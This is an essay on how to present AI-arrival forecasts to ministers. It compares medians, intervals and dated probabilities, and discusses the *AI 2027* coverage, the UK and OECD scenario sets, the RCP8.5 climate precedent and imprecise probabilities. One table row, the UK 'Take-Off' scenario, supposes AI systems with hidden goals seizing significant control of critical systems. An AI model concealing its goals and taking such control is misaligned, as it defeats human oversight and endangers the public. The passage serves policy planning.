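Agreement between methods also calls for some caution. The AI Futures Project combines three methods, based on coding uplift, METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than if three independent teams had reached the same date.

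An average also hides how far apart the forecasters are. The combined 25% for 2030 would be the same if all three had said 25%. Some critics also think any single distribution is too precise for this subject. Readers of the August update disagreed about whether the group should present a single view. One said he would not change his own view much until Kokotajlo and Lifland had persuaded each other, while another found it informative that people with similar information disagreed. A briefer can satisfy both by giving the average first and the individual forecasts below it.

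### Four ways to report the result

The combined forecast of Ames, Burke and Cole could reach a minister in any of these forms:

- **Median:** transformative AI is as likely as not by about 2039.
- **80% interval:** it will probably arrive between 2028 and some time after 2100.
- **Probability by a date:** there is a 25% chance by the end of 2030 and a 52% chance by the end of 2040.
- **Probability per term of office:** there is a 12% chance during the current US presidential term and a 20% chance during the next.

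The median is the easiest figure to remember and to misuse. The interval conveys uncertainty but doesn't show where within it most of the probability lies. Halstead's 80% interval for the automated coder, 2027 to 2050, sounds noncommittal, yet Halstead gives a 50% chance of arrival by January 2029.

A probability by a date is usually the best choice, because the briefer can choose the date to suit the decision. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee that AI companies were trying to automate the whole process of AI research. His guess was "about 50% chance by end of 2028". This is much better than saying "2028", because it makes clear that he sees about an even chance of a later date. But it is still a median. A second date, such as one with a 10% chance, would have shown the senators how soon they might need to respond.

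Ord uses presidential terms to show what planners lose by relying on one date. He calculates that Kokotajlo's March distribution gave a 28% chance to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. The next term was the most likely, but a government that planned only for it would be unprepared for an early arrival and would miss the opportunities of a late one. The same calculation for the invented forecasters gives:

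| When transformative AI arrives | Ames | Burke | Cole | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current presidential term (to the end of 2028) | 24% | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Next term (2029 to 2032) | 36% | 17% | 8% | 20% |
| The two terms after that (2033 to 2040) | 20% | 23% | 15% | 19% |
| Later or never | 20% | 50% | 75% | 48% |

(The averages add up to 99% because of rounding.)

Officials already think in terms of office, and this form shows them how likely they are to be in charge when transformative AI arrives. But a minister could read the average as an 88% chance that dealing with it will be someone else's responsibility. The briefer should therefore say which measures a government would have to start this term to have ready for the next. In countries without fixed terms, budget periods would work just as well.

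### How *AI 2027* became a prediction

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI forecast of recent years, has a date in its title and describes in detail a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read it, and it drew a lot of attention from AI researchers and the media.

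Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024. By February 2025, two months before publication, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031 at publication. The team considered setting the story a year later but decided that this would take too much work and wouldn't change the lessons. 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode. Co-author Scott Alexander's launch announcement, *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, described the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower.

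Many journalists treated the title as a confident prediction anyway. In November 2025 the team added a note near the top saying that they did not know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians had been somewhat later. When the team published new forecasts a few weeks later, the *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

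The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the errors in this and similar articles. Some journalists implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old mode with a new figure based on median estimates, which exaggerated the change. They also attributed a date to Kokotajlo that came from Lifland's settings, which the group's website displayed by default. The forecasts had moved later, but by less than the articles implied. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

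The group accepts that it did not display its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Its wording also left room for confusion. In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team had tried to write what it thought was "most likely", but that people could debate whether this meant the median or the mode.

The supposed delay did not last. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of the year. By August it was November 2027. The AI 2027 scenario has held up fairly well. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and by August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, the automated coder would arrive in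 mid-2027.

Ord worries that none of this will matter if 2027 ends without a dramatic event, because people will remember that the forecasters named a year and may dismiss both them and the wider field. A forecast could be off by a year or two, which is very good for this subject, and the public could still see it as a failure.

Some readers think the team should have chosen 2029 or 2030, which would have matched its medians better and kept the scenario relevant for longer. Others reply that a serious risk deserves a warning even when it is less than 50% likely to come so soon. That is a good reason to write about 2027, but not to put the year in the title without a probability. The group's July 2026 proposal, *AI 2040*, also has a year in its title. The group wants to delay superintelligence until then, so a reader who takes 2040 for its new forecast will be badly wrong.

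Headline writers can create the same problem from a forecast with no date in its title. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), a November article for the defence news site Defense One, appeared under a headline saying that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". "May" and "as soon as" make that claim almost impossible to disprove. Applied to transformative AI, it would fit both Ames's 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and Cole's 1%. A briefer who expects to be quoted should put the probability in the same sentence as the date, so that the two are harder to separate.

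### Wide ranges and convenient dates

A briefer who gives a wide range instead of a single year may appear to know nothing. Ord imagines explaining Kokotajlo's distribution to an intelligent policymaker, who concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea, since AI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now, and there is a one in five chance that even this range is wrong. Ord considers this a pretty good summary. He says it undersells the information in the distribution but is far better than summarizing it as "4 years".

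A wide range of dates, stated alone, leaves out much of the useful information in the distribution behind it. The combined interval for Ames, Burke and Cole runs from 2028 to after 2100, which appears to rule out almost nothing. But the same distribution gives a 25% chance of arrival by the end of 2030, five times the threshold at which the minister should pay for a cheap measure that works at once. The minister needs that probability to decide whether to act, and the interval doesn't show it.

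Ord says he doesn't yet know the best way to explain this to people who aren't used to distributions. He has suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. That is short and gives both an early and a late date, but "can't rule out" could mean a 1% chance or a 20% chance. The combined forecast puts the chance of arrival before 2030 at nearly one in five, and a briefer who has that number should include it.

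A minister may also accept the whole range but plan only for the most convenient part of it. Ord expects many ministers to do this, on the grounds that experts consider a date such as 2045 credible. He compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts consider that credible too. A responsible mayor would plan an evacuation in case the eruption comes soon, and start building barriers against the lava in case there is time to finish them.

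The minister also cannot wait for the experts to agree. Ord thinks the uncertainty is unlikely to clear up until events are under way and only the crudest responses are still possible. Planning only for the early end of the range has drawbacks too, since a government convinced that everything will be over by 2028 would never train inspectors who become useful in 2033. To discourage both waiting and planning only for early dates, a briefer can state what the country would lack if AI came at the early end, in 2029, and what it would have wasted or neglected if AI came at the late end, in 2045.

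### Whether to concentrate on early arrival

Even with a broad distribution, a government might reasonably spend more on planning for early arrival than the probabilities alone suggest, because it would be least prepared then. Ord strongly recommends this kind of hedging to governments, academics and civil society. Some of his critics also accept that the distribution is broad, but think most people working on AI risk should concentrate on the next few years.

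One critic, who gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, offers several reasons to prepare for an early arrival. Fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, so each of them matters more. Policies are easier to design for a world that resembles today's. An early arrival would also be more dangerous, which makes preparation more valuable. And work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if AI comes late, whereas a ten-year project helps little if AI comes in three years.

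Ord agrees about neglect and says it sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. But he thinks specialists in AI risk already lean heavily towards early dates, and that some may have gone beyond hedging to betting on them. Slow projects can be worth the risk of finishing too late because their benefits are sometimes many times larger. For example, in 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members, and he estimates that it has had thousands of times the impact he would have had by giving on his own.

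Suppose a quick project is certain to succeed, but transformative AI has a probability *q* of arriving before a slow project delivers its benefit and making it worthless. The slow project is better on average if its benefit is more than 1 / (1 − *q*) times the quick project's. For a five-year project, Ord's *q* is about 20%, so the benefit must be more than 1.25 times as large. Ames's *q* is about 55%, so it must be more than about 2.2 times as large. Neglect increases the required benefit further, but even Ames should sometimes choose the slow project. Ord guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years, it is still the best about half the time after considering them.

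Ord is also less confident that work designed for an early arrival will still be useful if AI arrives later. By 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, and different companies may lead the industry. US controls on exports of advanced chips to China could slow a rival if AI arrives soon. But if it arrives in 2035, Ord says, the controls will have given China thirteen years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and may have helped it get ahead. Another critic of focusing on early arrival points out that AI companies use the prospect of it to justify racing each other, which can bring the date closer.

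The disagreement is partly about who should do what. Individuals can specialise in the period where they have the most to offer, so someone who can help now doesn't also need a plan for 2045. A government has enough people to work on several periods at once. Ord thinks most governments give too little weight to an early arrival, so he and his critics would both advise a minister who has done nothing yet to start by preparing for one.

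## Declining to give a probability and offering scenarios instead

A briefer could also leave out probabilities and describe several possible futures for the minister to plan for. Some critics favour this because they think the available numbers are guesses that no government should act on. Others think officials prepare better by working through a range of futures than by arguing about which is most likely. In 2026 the British government and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, each published AI scenarios without giving probabilities.

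### The case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They start from the premise that a government that restricts people's freedom needs a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject. If it stopped companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, for example, those who lost out could fairly ask where the probability behind the ban came from.

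Probability estimates are usually based on past experience. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

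A good theory can make up for missing experience. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to help work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable model of technological progress and government.

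That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which varies widely from one forecaster to another. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months estimating the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 and trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median estimate was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower, too close to zero to read off the published graph.

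Track records can't show whom to believe about very rare events, because mistakes about them barely affect a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and their scores on those questions are almost equal. Two standard ways of scoring forecasts are the logarithmic score and the Brier score. With a floor of *ε*, telling the two forecasters apart takes on the order of 1/*ε*⁴ forecasts under the first and 1/*ε*⁶ under the second. For a floor of 1%, that is roughly a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

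### How much of this applies to arrival dates

Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results or economic effects, because someone who has predicted earlier milestones well will probably do well on later ones. The arrival of transformative AI is between a milestone and an extinction. Like an extinction, it can happen only once and has no close precedent, but forecasters can test themselves on many smaller developments along the way.

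The objection about past experience applies almost fully. The probability from Laplace's rule tripled when the count of past failures began in 2012 instead of 1956, a much larger difference than an insurer would tolerate. The objection about theory applies too. Some forecasters have used the computing power of the human brain to estimate when AGI will arrive, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this far shakier than those about asteroids. Trends such as METR's time horizons are better grounded, but they don't give a date by themselves.

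But arrival forecasts are much closer together than extinction forecasts. Ames's probability for the end of 2030 is about eight times Cole's, and for 2050 it is just over twice Cole's. Among real forecasts, Ord's probability for the late 2030s is about two and a half times that of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. A minister can't tell whether a danger deserves any attention if experts disagree a hundredfold, but can often manage an eightfold disagreement. All three invented forecasters, for example, would still pay for a cheap measure with a 5% threshold.

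The objection about track records is weakest here, because the probabilities are not tiny. Suppose that developments of a certain kind happen 20% of the time, and one forecaster always says 20% while another always says 50%. After about two dozen independent developments, the first has roughly a 95% chance of having the better Brier score. AI milestones aren't independent, since a single breakthrough can bring several forward at once, so in practice telling the forecasters apart would take more than two dozen, but still far fewer than a hundred million.

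How strong a justification the government needs depends mostly on what it wants to do. A ban on releasing AI models places a heavy burden on people who may reject the forecast behind it, so its supporters need more than a survey average. The case for hiring inspectors can be much weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor say that lower-stakes measures, such as preparing for economic disruption, don't have to satisfy every reasonable person. They also want every forecast to come with a clear account of its evidence and method, which is good advice for any briefer. But they are too strict in saying that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' opinions, because these surveys are good evidence that researchers disagree, even if they are poor evidence of when AI will arrive.

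### The estimate behind a refusal

In reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) argues that numbers make forecasters accountable and let everyone see how they respond to news. Hickman worked for Metaculus and uses one of its questions as an example. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. They raised this to 45% by 28 January 2022 and to 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility" and Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". An official could have followed the Metaculus number as it rose, but would have struggled to combine the headlines into anything useful.

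This is a single success, and it comes from geopolitics, where Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasting works. Hickman's more general point is that stating numbers reveals differences in how people reason. She imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1% chance. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an attack that would leave the risk at one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. The error supports Hickman's case, since nobody could have found it if this person had only said that extinction was "very unlikely".

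Hickman also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on estimates of their own. They think restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they tell governments to reject them and choose policies that suit "a range of possible estimates". Hickman asks how much the risk would increase, and what range they mean. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly asks how they can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if nobody can estimate the risk, and suggests that their policies should also work if the risk is high.

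Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in effect, that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That rule is reasonable for a ban, but it doesn't settle whether to fund wage insurance or train inspectors, because doing nothing also harms people. A minister who rejects either measure is also assuming some probability. Unless the minister states it as a number, they can't defend it and nobody else can correct it.

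### The British government's five scenarios

Hickman would use probabilities alongside scenarios, but the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers scenarios alone. The office, which advises British ministers, developed its first scenarios in 2023, and departments have used them to test policies. Officials later rewrote the whole set because AI, investment and geopolitics had changed so much.

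For the original set, the office and more than 70 experts identified five uncertainties that would matter most, including how capable AI becomes and who controls it. They described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Checking every outcome against every other removed the combinations that made no sense and left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, officials made job losses a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI, and rated each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six.

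| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited use and few job losses |
| Open Frontier | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Freely available models nearly catch up, and misuse is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most humans at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom, with people still involved in most work |
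| Transformation Economy | Equal to most humans at most cognitive tasks | Widespread job losses, with most profits going abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI systems with hidden goals gain significant control of critical systems |

Departments are supposed to ask what each scenario would mean for their area. Officials working on wage insurance, for example, could ask whether the scheme would survive the job losses in Transformation Economy and how much money it would waste in Slow Burn. The office also suggests using the scenarios for contingency planning and early warning, and wants them to be a shared baseline so that departments plan consistently. It offers to help departments apply them.

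The Government Office for Science puts the likelihood of each scenario "outside the scope" of its work, explaining that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". This very strict version of Knight's distinction goes too far. More data have not settled when advanced AI will arrive, but they have moved Metaculus's average date by about forty years.

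A better reason to leave out the odds is that the government's own decisions will change them. Forecasters can get round this simply by stating what they assume about policy, as the AI Futures Project does. The office based the British scenarios on the assumption that the UK government does nothing new, so it could have given odds on the same assumption.

### The OECD's four scenarios

For the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four futures that differ mainly in how fast AI improves:

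- **Progress Stalls:** AI stays at about the level of late 2025, doing tasks that take people hours but with a lot of human support.
- **Progress Slows:** AI becomes a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take people hours or days.
- **Progress Continues:** AI can do many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month.
- **Progress Accelerates:** AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals on its own.

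The team reviewed the research, interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, and extrapolated past trends to make the scenarios concrete. They scored each scenario on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling physical objects, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. In Progress Accelerates, AI scores 5 on seven abilities and 4 on the two that involve robots and physical work. The team also gives evidence against this scenario, including a trial in which AI assistants did not make expert programmers more productive. A group of OECD advisers then reviewed the drafts.

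Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities because they consider the future of AI too uncertain. They conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of their four scenarios and that policymakers should consider the full range. But when they asked the nine specialists what level of AI performance to expect by 2030, the answers matched the two middle scenarios. All nine thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible, and some included superintelligence in that range.

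This information is very useful to a minister, but it appears in a short chapter near the end. The executive summary mentions only that the experts were highly uncertain and agreed that no scenario could be ruled out. A minister who read only the summary could easily think that the experts considered a complete stall and human-level AI equally likely. The word "plausible" doesn't help, because it fits both Ames's 50% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030 and Cole's 6%.

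The evidence in the OECD paper ends in October 2025, and AI has since advanced well past the level at which it stalls in the first scenario. A forecaster who had assigned that scenario a probability could now lower it. Because the OECD scenarios have no probabilities, readers must wait for a new edition or decide for themselves that the first scenario no longer counts.

### Likelihoods that the scenario reports imply

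A report that gives no probabilities still contains judgements about likelihood. In its key findings, the Government Office for Science says that AI will "likely" work even more autonomously by 2030 and that the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated". But in its Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at the leading edge. A careful reader will conclude that the office considers this scenario one of the less likely ones, although it officially has no view.

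The choice of scenarios is also a judgement. Even the lowest capability rating in the British set describes AI substantially better than today's, so the set has no equivalent of Progress Stalls. The British officials wrote several months after the OECD team and may have had good reason to leave out a stall. But they had to decide that it was too unlikely to include, and departments that use their scenarios will be relying on that decision.

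Vague words can replace probabilities. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, draws on a 2025 exercise that CIGI held with Canada's Privy Council Office. It recommends immediate action on the most challenging scenarios, partly because of their "increasing plausibility". That phrase means the scenarios have become more probable, but a minister can't tell whether the probability has gone from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%.

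Some readers will count the scenarios to get a probability. If every scenario were equally likely, the chance that AI will match or beat people at nearly all cognitive tasks by 2030 would be one in five in the British set and one in four in the OECD's. The British set also groups its scenarios into three levels of capability, and counting those gives one in three. These figures come entirely from how the writers divided up the future.

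A report can give both scenarios and probabilities. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe*, which looks three years ahead, has a chapter on the forces behind each projection and their probabilities, and asks readers to comment on those estimates.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists have been arguing for a quarter of a century about whether to offer scenarios without probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions. Six modelling teams produced them from four stories about population, economic growth and technology, and assumed no new climate policies. The panel assigned no probabilities and called the scenarios "equally valid", but it had excluded outlying "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios.

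In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, the climatologist Schneider (2001) objected that the world can't fight global warming without first assessing how likely it is. He thought experts should supply the odds. The IPCC (2007) later summarised this side of the dispute as saying that if experts don't give probabilities, decision makers will make up their own, without the techniques experts use to control well-known biases.

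Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied two months later in the same journal, *Nature*. Both had helped write the 40 scenarios, and Nakicenovic had led the work. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, they wanted scientists to research all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur".

Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) made the case more fully in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They accept probabilities for some physical quantities, such as how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, because scientists can compare models with past temperatures. But emissions depend on population, technology and economic growth, which influence each other and may behave differently this century from last. Probabilities for emissions could therefore be badly wrong, and a government that trusted them might prepare for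 too few outcomes. Officials also tend to believe whichever expert's odds fit their own values and priorities.

Lempert and colleagues propose starting with the available policies and looking for one that works acceptably in many futures. Only then would they ask how likely the futures in which it still does badly would have to be to justify choosing a different policy. They admit that this method is also subjective, because analysts have to choose which futures to include. They also accept that ordinary probabilities are probably more useful where science can firmly define the problem.

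By these standards, AI arrival dates are much more like emissions than like the physics of warming. They depend on investment, invention and politics, and past data constrain them only loosely. This is a serious reason not to treat any one forecast as a fact, but Schneider's point about what readers do when experts offer no odds still applies. By mid-2001, some climate modellers who needed probabilities had treated 35 of the 40 scenarios as equally likely.

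### How a high-end scenario became "business as usual"

Climate modellers later adopted a new set of four scenarios, and what happened to the highest one is the best available test of Schneider's prediction. It is called RCP8.5, after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it reaches by 2100. According to Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, its creators intended it as a high-end case. More than 90% of the other published scenarios without climate policy had lower emissions. The creators wrote that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of the four.

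Hundreds of scientific papers nevertheless presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the path the world would follow without climate policy. It was the only one of the four scenarios that assumed no such policy, so researchers who wanted a comparison used it. Its developers had also described it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario". They meant that it was at the high end of the range of business-as-usual scenarios, but readers overlooked the words "high-emission". Keywan Riahi, who led that work, told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer.

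In January 2020 Hausfather and the climate policy expert Glen Peters criticised this habit in *Nature*. *Worst climate scenario probably won't happen, scientists say* (Harvey, 2020) reports that they thought it could distort policy. Most experts then expected about 3°C of warming, while RCP8.5 could bring as much as 5°C. Policymakers who started from 5°C would greatly overestimate the cost of staying below 2°C and might decide the target was hopeless.

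Gavin (2020), in the RealClimate blog post *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the term "business as usual" in response to the criticism, but considered that change "not very substantive". The scenario remained scientifically useful because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation.

Experts don't have to agree on a probability for it to correct a mistake as large as this misreading. Hausfather cites a survey in which energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among futures without climate policy, and a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus that gave a 35% chance of exceeding it by 2100. These estimates differ sevenfold, nearly as much as those of Ames and Cole for 2030. But both are below 50%, so either would have shown readers that RCP8.5 was not the expected outcome.

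RCP8.5's rank among published scenarios was a poor substitute for a probability. The scenario was in the top tenth for heating, which a reader could easily mistake for a 10% chance. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024) explains that modellers had not designed the underlying scenarios to be equally likely, so the share of scenarios above a given level is not a probability.

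In 2026 the scientists who design the climate scenarios retired RCP8.5 and its successor because they judged emissions that high to be implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends. President Trump responded that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026), treating a scenario that came with no probability as a failed prediction.

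The highest of the new scenarios has lower emissions than its predecessor, although warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100, according to the WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*. The new set has already run into the same problem. In September, Hausfather co-wrote a *New York Times* article that described it as a new round of "forecasts", although he had spent years warning people not to read scenarios as predictions. In a hostile response, *Fool Us Once*, Pielke (2026) objected that the scenarios are not forecasts.

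### Readers who supply their own odds

The history of RCP8.5 supports Schneider's prediction that readers would supply their own odds if experts did not. Many of those readers were scientists who could have checked the original paper, so busy ministers are unlikely to do better. Lempert and colleagues were right to worry that officials would believe whichever odds suited them, but leaving out the odds doesn't solve this problem, because officials can just as easily choose a convenient scenario.

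This is only one case, and the absence of odds was not the only cause, since much of the misreading came from the label "business as usual". Publishing probabilities doesn't guarantee a careful reading either. The *AI 2027* team did so, and journalists still treated its title as a confident prediction. Both groups had warned readers, but in a less prominent place than the phrase people remembered.

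A briefer who offers ministers three AI scenarios (arrival in 2029, arrival in 2045 and no arrival this century) without probabilities should expect them to supply their own. One minister might treat the scenarios as equally likely, which would give a one in three chance of no arrival this century. Ames, Burke and Cole put that chance at 13% on average, and Cole's estimate, the highest of the three, is 25%. Another minister might settle on 2045 because it is in the middle, or on 2029 because it makes the most dramatic story.

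If the briefer's colleagues can't agree on a number, the briefer can still state with each scenario what it assumes and who expects it. For the 2029 scenario, the briefer could write, "One of our three forecasters thinks AI is as likely as not to transform society by the end of 2030, and the other two think this is unlikely." This sentence should go directly under the scenario's title, where anyone who quotes the title will see it.

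## Giving lower and upper bounds on the probability

Forecasters who can't agree on a probability may still agree on its limits. Ames, Burke and Cole all think there is at least a 6% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030, and none of them puts the chance above 50%. A briefer can give the minister both bounds without choosing a number in between.

Philosophers call this an imprecise probability, a set of probability distributions with none singled out as the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold exact opinions, while the committee as a whole represents the belief. The lower and upper bounds on an event's probability are the lowest and highest probabilities that any member gives it.

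### Drawing a probability box

A probability box, or p-box, gives these bounds for the cumulative probability at every date. Climate scientists also use p-boxes, for sea-level rise. For the three invented forecasters, the bounds are:

| Transformative AI by the end of | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2% | 24% |
| 2030 | 6% | 50% |
| 2035 | 16% | 70% |
| 2040 | 25% | 80% |
| 2050 | 40% | 90% |
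| 2100 | 75% | 97% |

Cole gives the lowest probability at every date and Ames the highest, so their forecasts form the edges of the box and Burke's lies inside it. The box also bounds dates. The median arrival date could be anywhere from 2030 to 2060, and the date by which AI has a 10% chance of having arrived could be anywhere from 2027 to 2032.

A p-box contains less information than the forecasts behind it. For example, the programme to train AI inspectors would be useful from 2033 to 2050. Ames and Cole both give a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives in those years, and Burke gives 38%. Someone with only the box could not work this out. In the box, the chance of arrival by the end of 2032 could be as high as 60% and the chance by 2050 as low as 40%, so both could be 50%, with no chance of arrival in between. Or the chance could be 10% by the end of 2032 and 90% by 2050, which leaves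 80% for the years between. The box therefore gives bounds of 0% and 80%, although the forecasts range only from 30% to 38%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that upper and lower bounds leave out part of a belief, and that only the full set of probability distributions represents it properly. A briefer should therefore keep the original forecasts and calculate new bounds for whatever period the decision depends on.

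### Wide dates and exact odds

A forecast can cover a wide range of dates and still give exact probabilities. The average of the three forecasts has an 80% interval from 2028 to after 2100, but it gives a single probability, 25%, of arrival by the end of 2030.

Suppose a ticket pays £100 if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030. Someone who believes the 25% should buy the ticket at any price below £25 and sell it at any price above that. Someone whose belief is the whole range from 6% to 50% has good reason to buy below £6 and sell above £50. Between those prices, some members of the "committee" would buy and others would sell, so the range doesn't determine which to do.

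A forecaster who is less sure of the date might widen the single distribution by moving some probability from the 2030s to the 2080s, but would still have an exact probability for every year. Bounds are useful when the briefer doubts those probabilities.

### A dispute over the numbers behind *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* forecasts prompted an argument about whether such doubts should affect what forecasters publish. One of the scenario's authors defended the exact figures in an online discussion, arguing that it is important to forecast when AGI will arrive and that a forecast covering all the relevant factors has to include some intuitive guesses. In the author's view, publishing a model built on those guesses still helps the public, because readers can see the reasoning more clearly than in a vague argument with no model.

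Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about rational belief under uncertainty, objected to the last step. He pointed out that the arrival of AGI has no precedent, that forecasters get little feedback on their intuitions about it, and that informed people still disagree. He advised forecasters to keep using probability but to publish distributions no more precise than the evidence justifies. For example, a modeller who has no reason to choose between 40 and 50 as the median for some input should keep both numbers and everything between them.

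The author agreed that nobody can pin down the inputs precisely and expected the disagreement to last, but still thought the model was valuable as a framework and as a clear account of the team's reasoning. DiGiovanni also liked the framework, but replied that if the team's beliefs ought to be imprecise, the transparent thing to do is publish an imprecise forecast, which can still contain numbers. Another participant objected that a range of numbers is not a probability, and that DiGiovanni was in effect refusing to state a median.

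A forecaster can satisfy both sides by publishing the model and running it with every input that seems defensible. For example, the AI Futures Project's simple model gives dates for the automated coder from September 2027 to May 2029, depending on the estimate of how much AI already speeds up software engineers. A team with no good way to choose between these estimates could report the whole range, and readers who trust one estimate could still look up its date. DiGiovanni is right that this is more transparent than a single date, but producing the range requires the sort of exact model that the other side defends.

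### Why a belief might have no exact number

DiGiovanni gives his full argument in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025). He describes someone trying to decide whether a pause in AI development would make a catastrophe less likely. A pause might give safety researchers time to catch up, or it might give an advantage to reckless developers who ignore it. After a lot of thought, this person can't say which effect is stronger but doesn't think they are equally strong either, so any exact probability would be arbitrary.

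A small piece of new evidence shows how this differs from thinking the odds are even. Nearly 34,000 people signed an open letter in favour of a pause. If the total rose to 40,000, someone who had thought the odds exactly even should lean slightly towards a pause, but DiGiovanni thinks someone with no idea how to weigh the arguments should still have no idea. Similarly, a minister who believes in exactly 25% and faces a measure with a 25% threshold should approve it after any small piece of news pointing to an earlier date. If the minister instead had a range of 6%–50% and the news moved it to 7%–51%, the choice would be as open as before.

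The philosopher James Joyce adds that a single probability does not show how much evidence is behind it, and he calls imprecise beliefs "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Suppose you have watched one coin land heads about half the time in a hundred tosses, and know nothing about a second coin, which may be heavily biased. If you had to give a single probability of heads, you would say 50% for both. With imprecise probabilities, you would say exactly 50% for the first coin and anything from 0% to 100% for the second.

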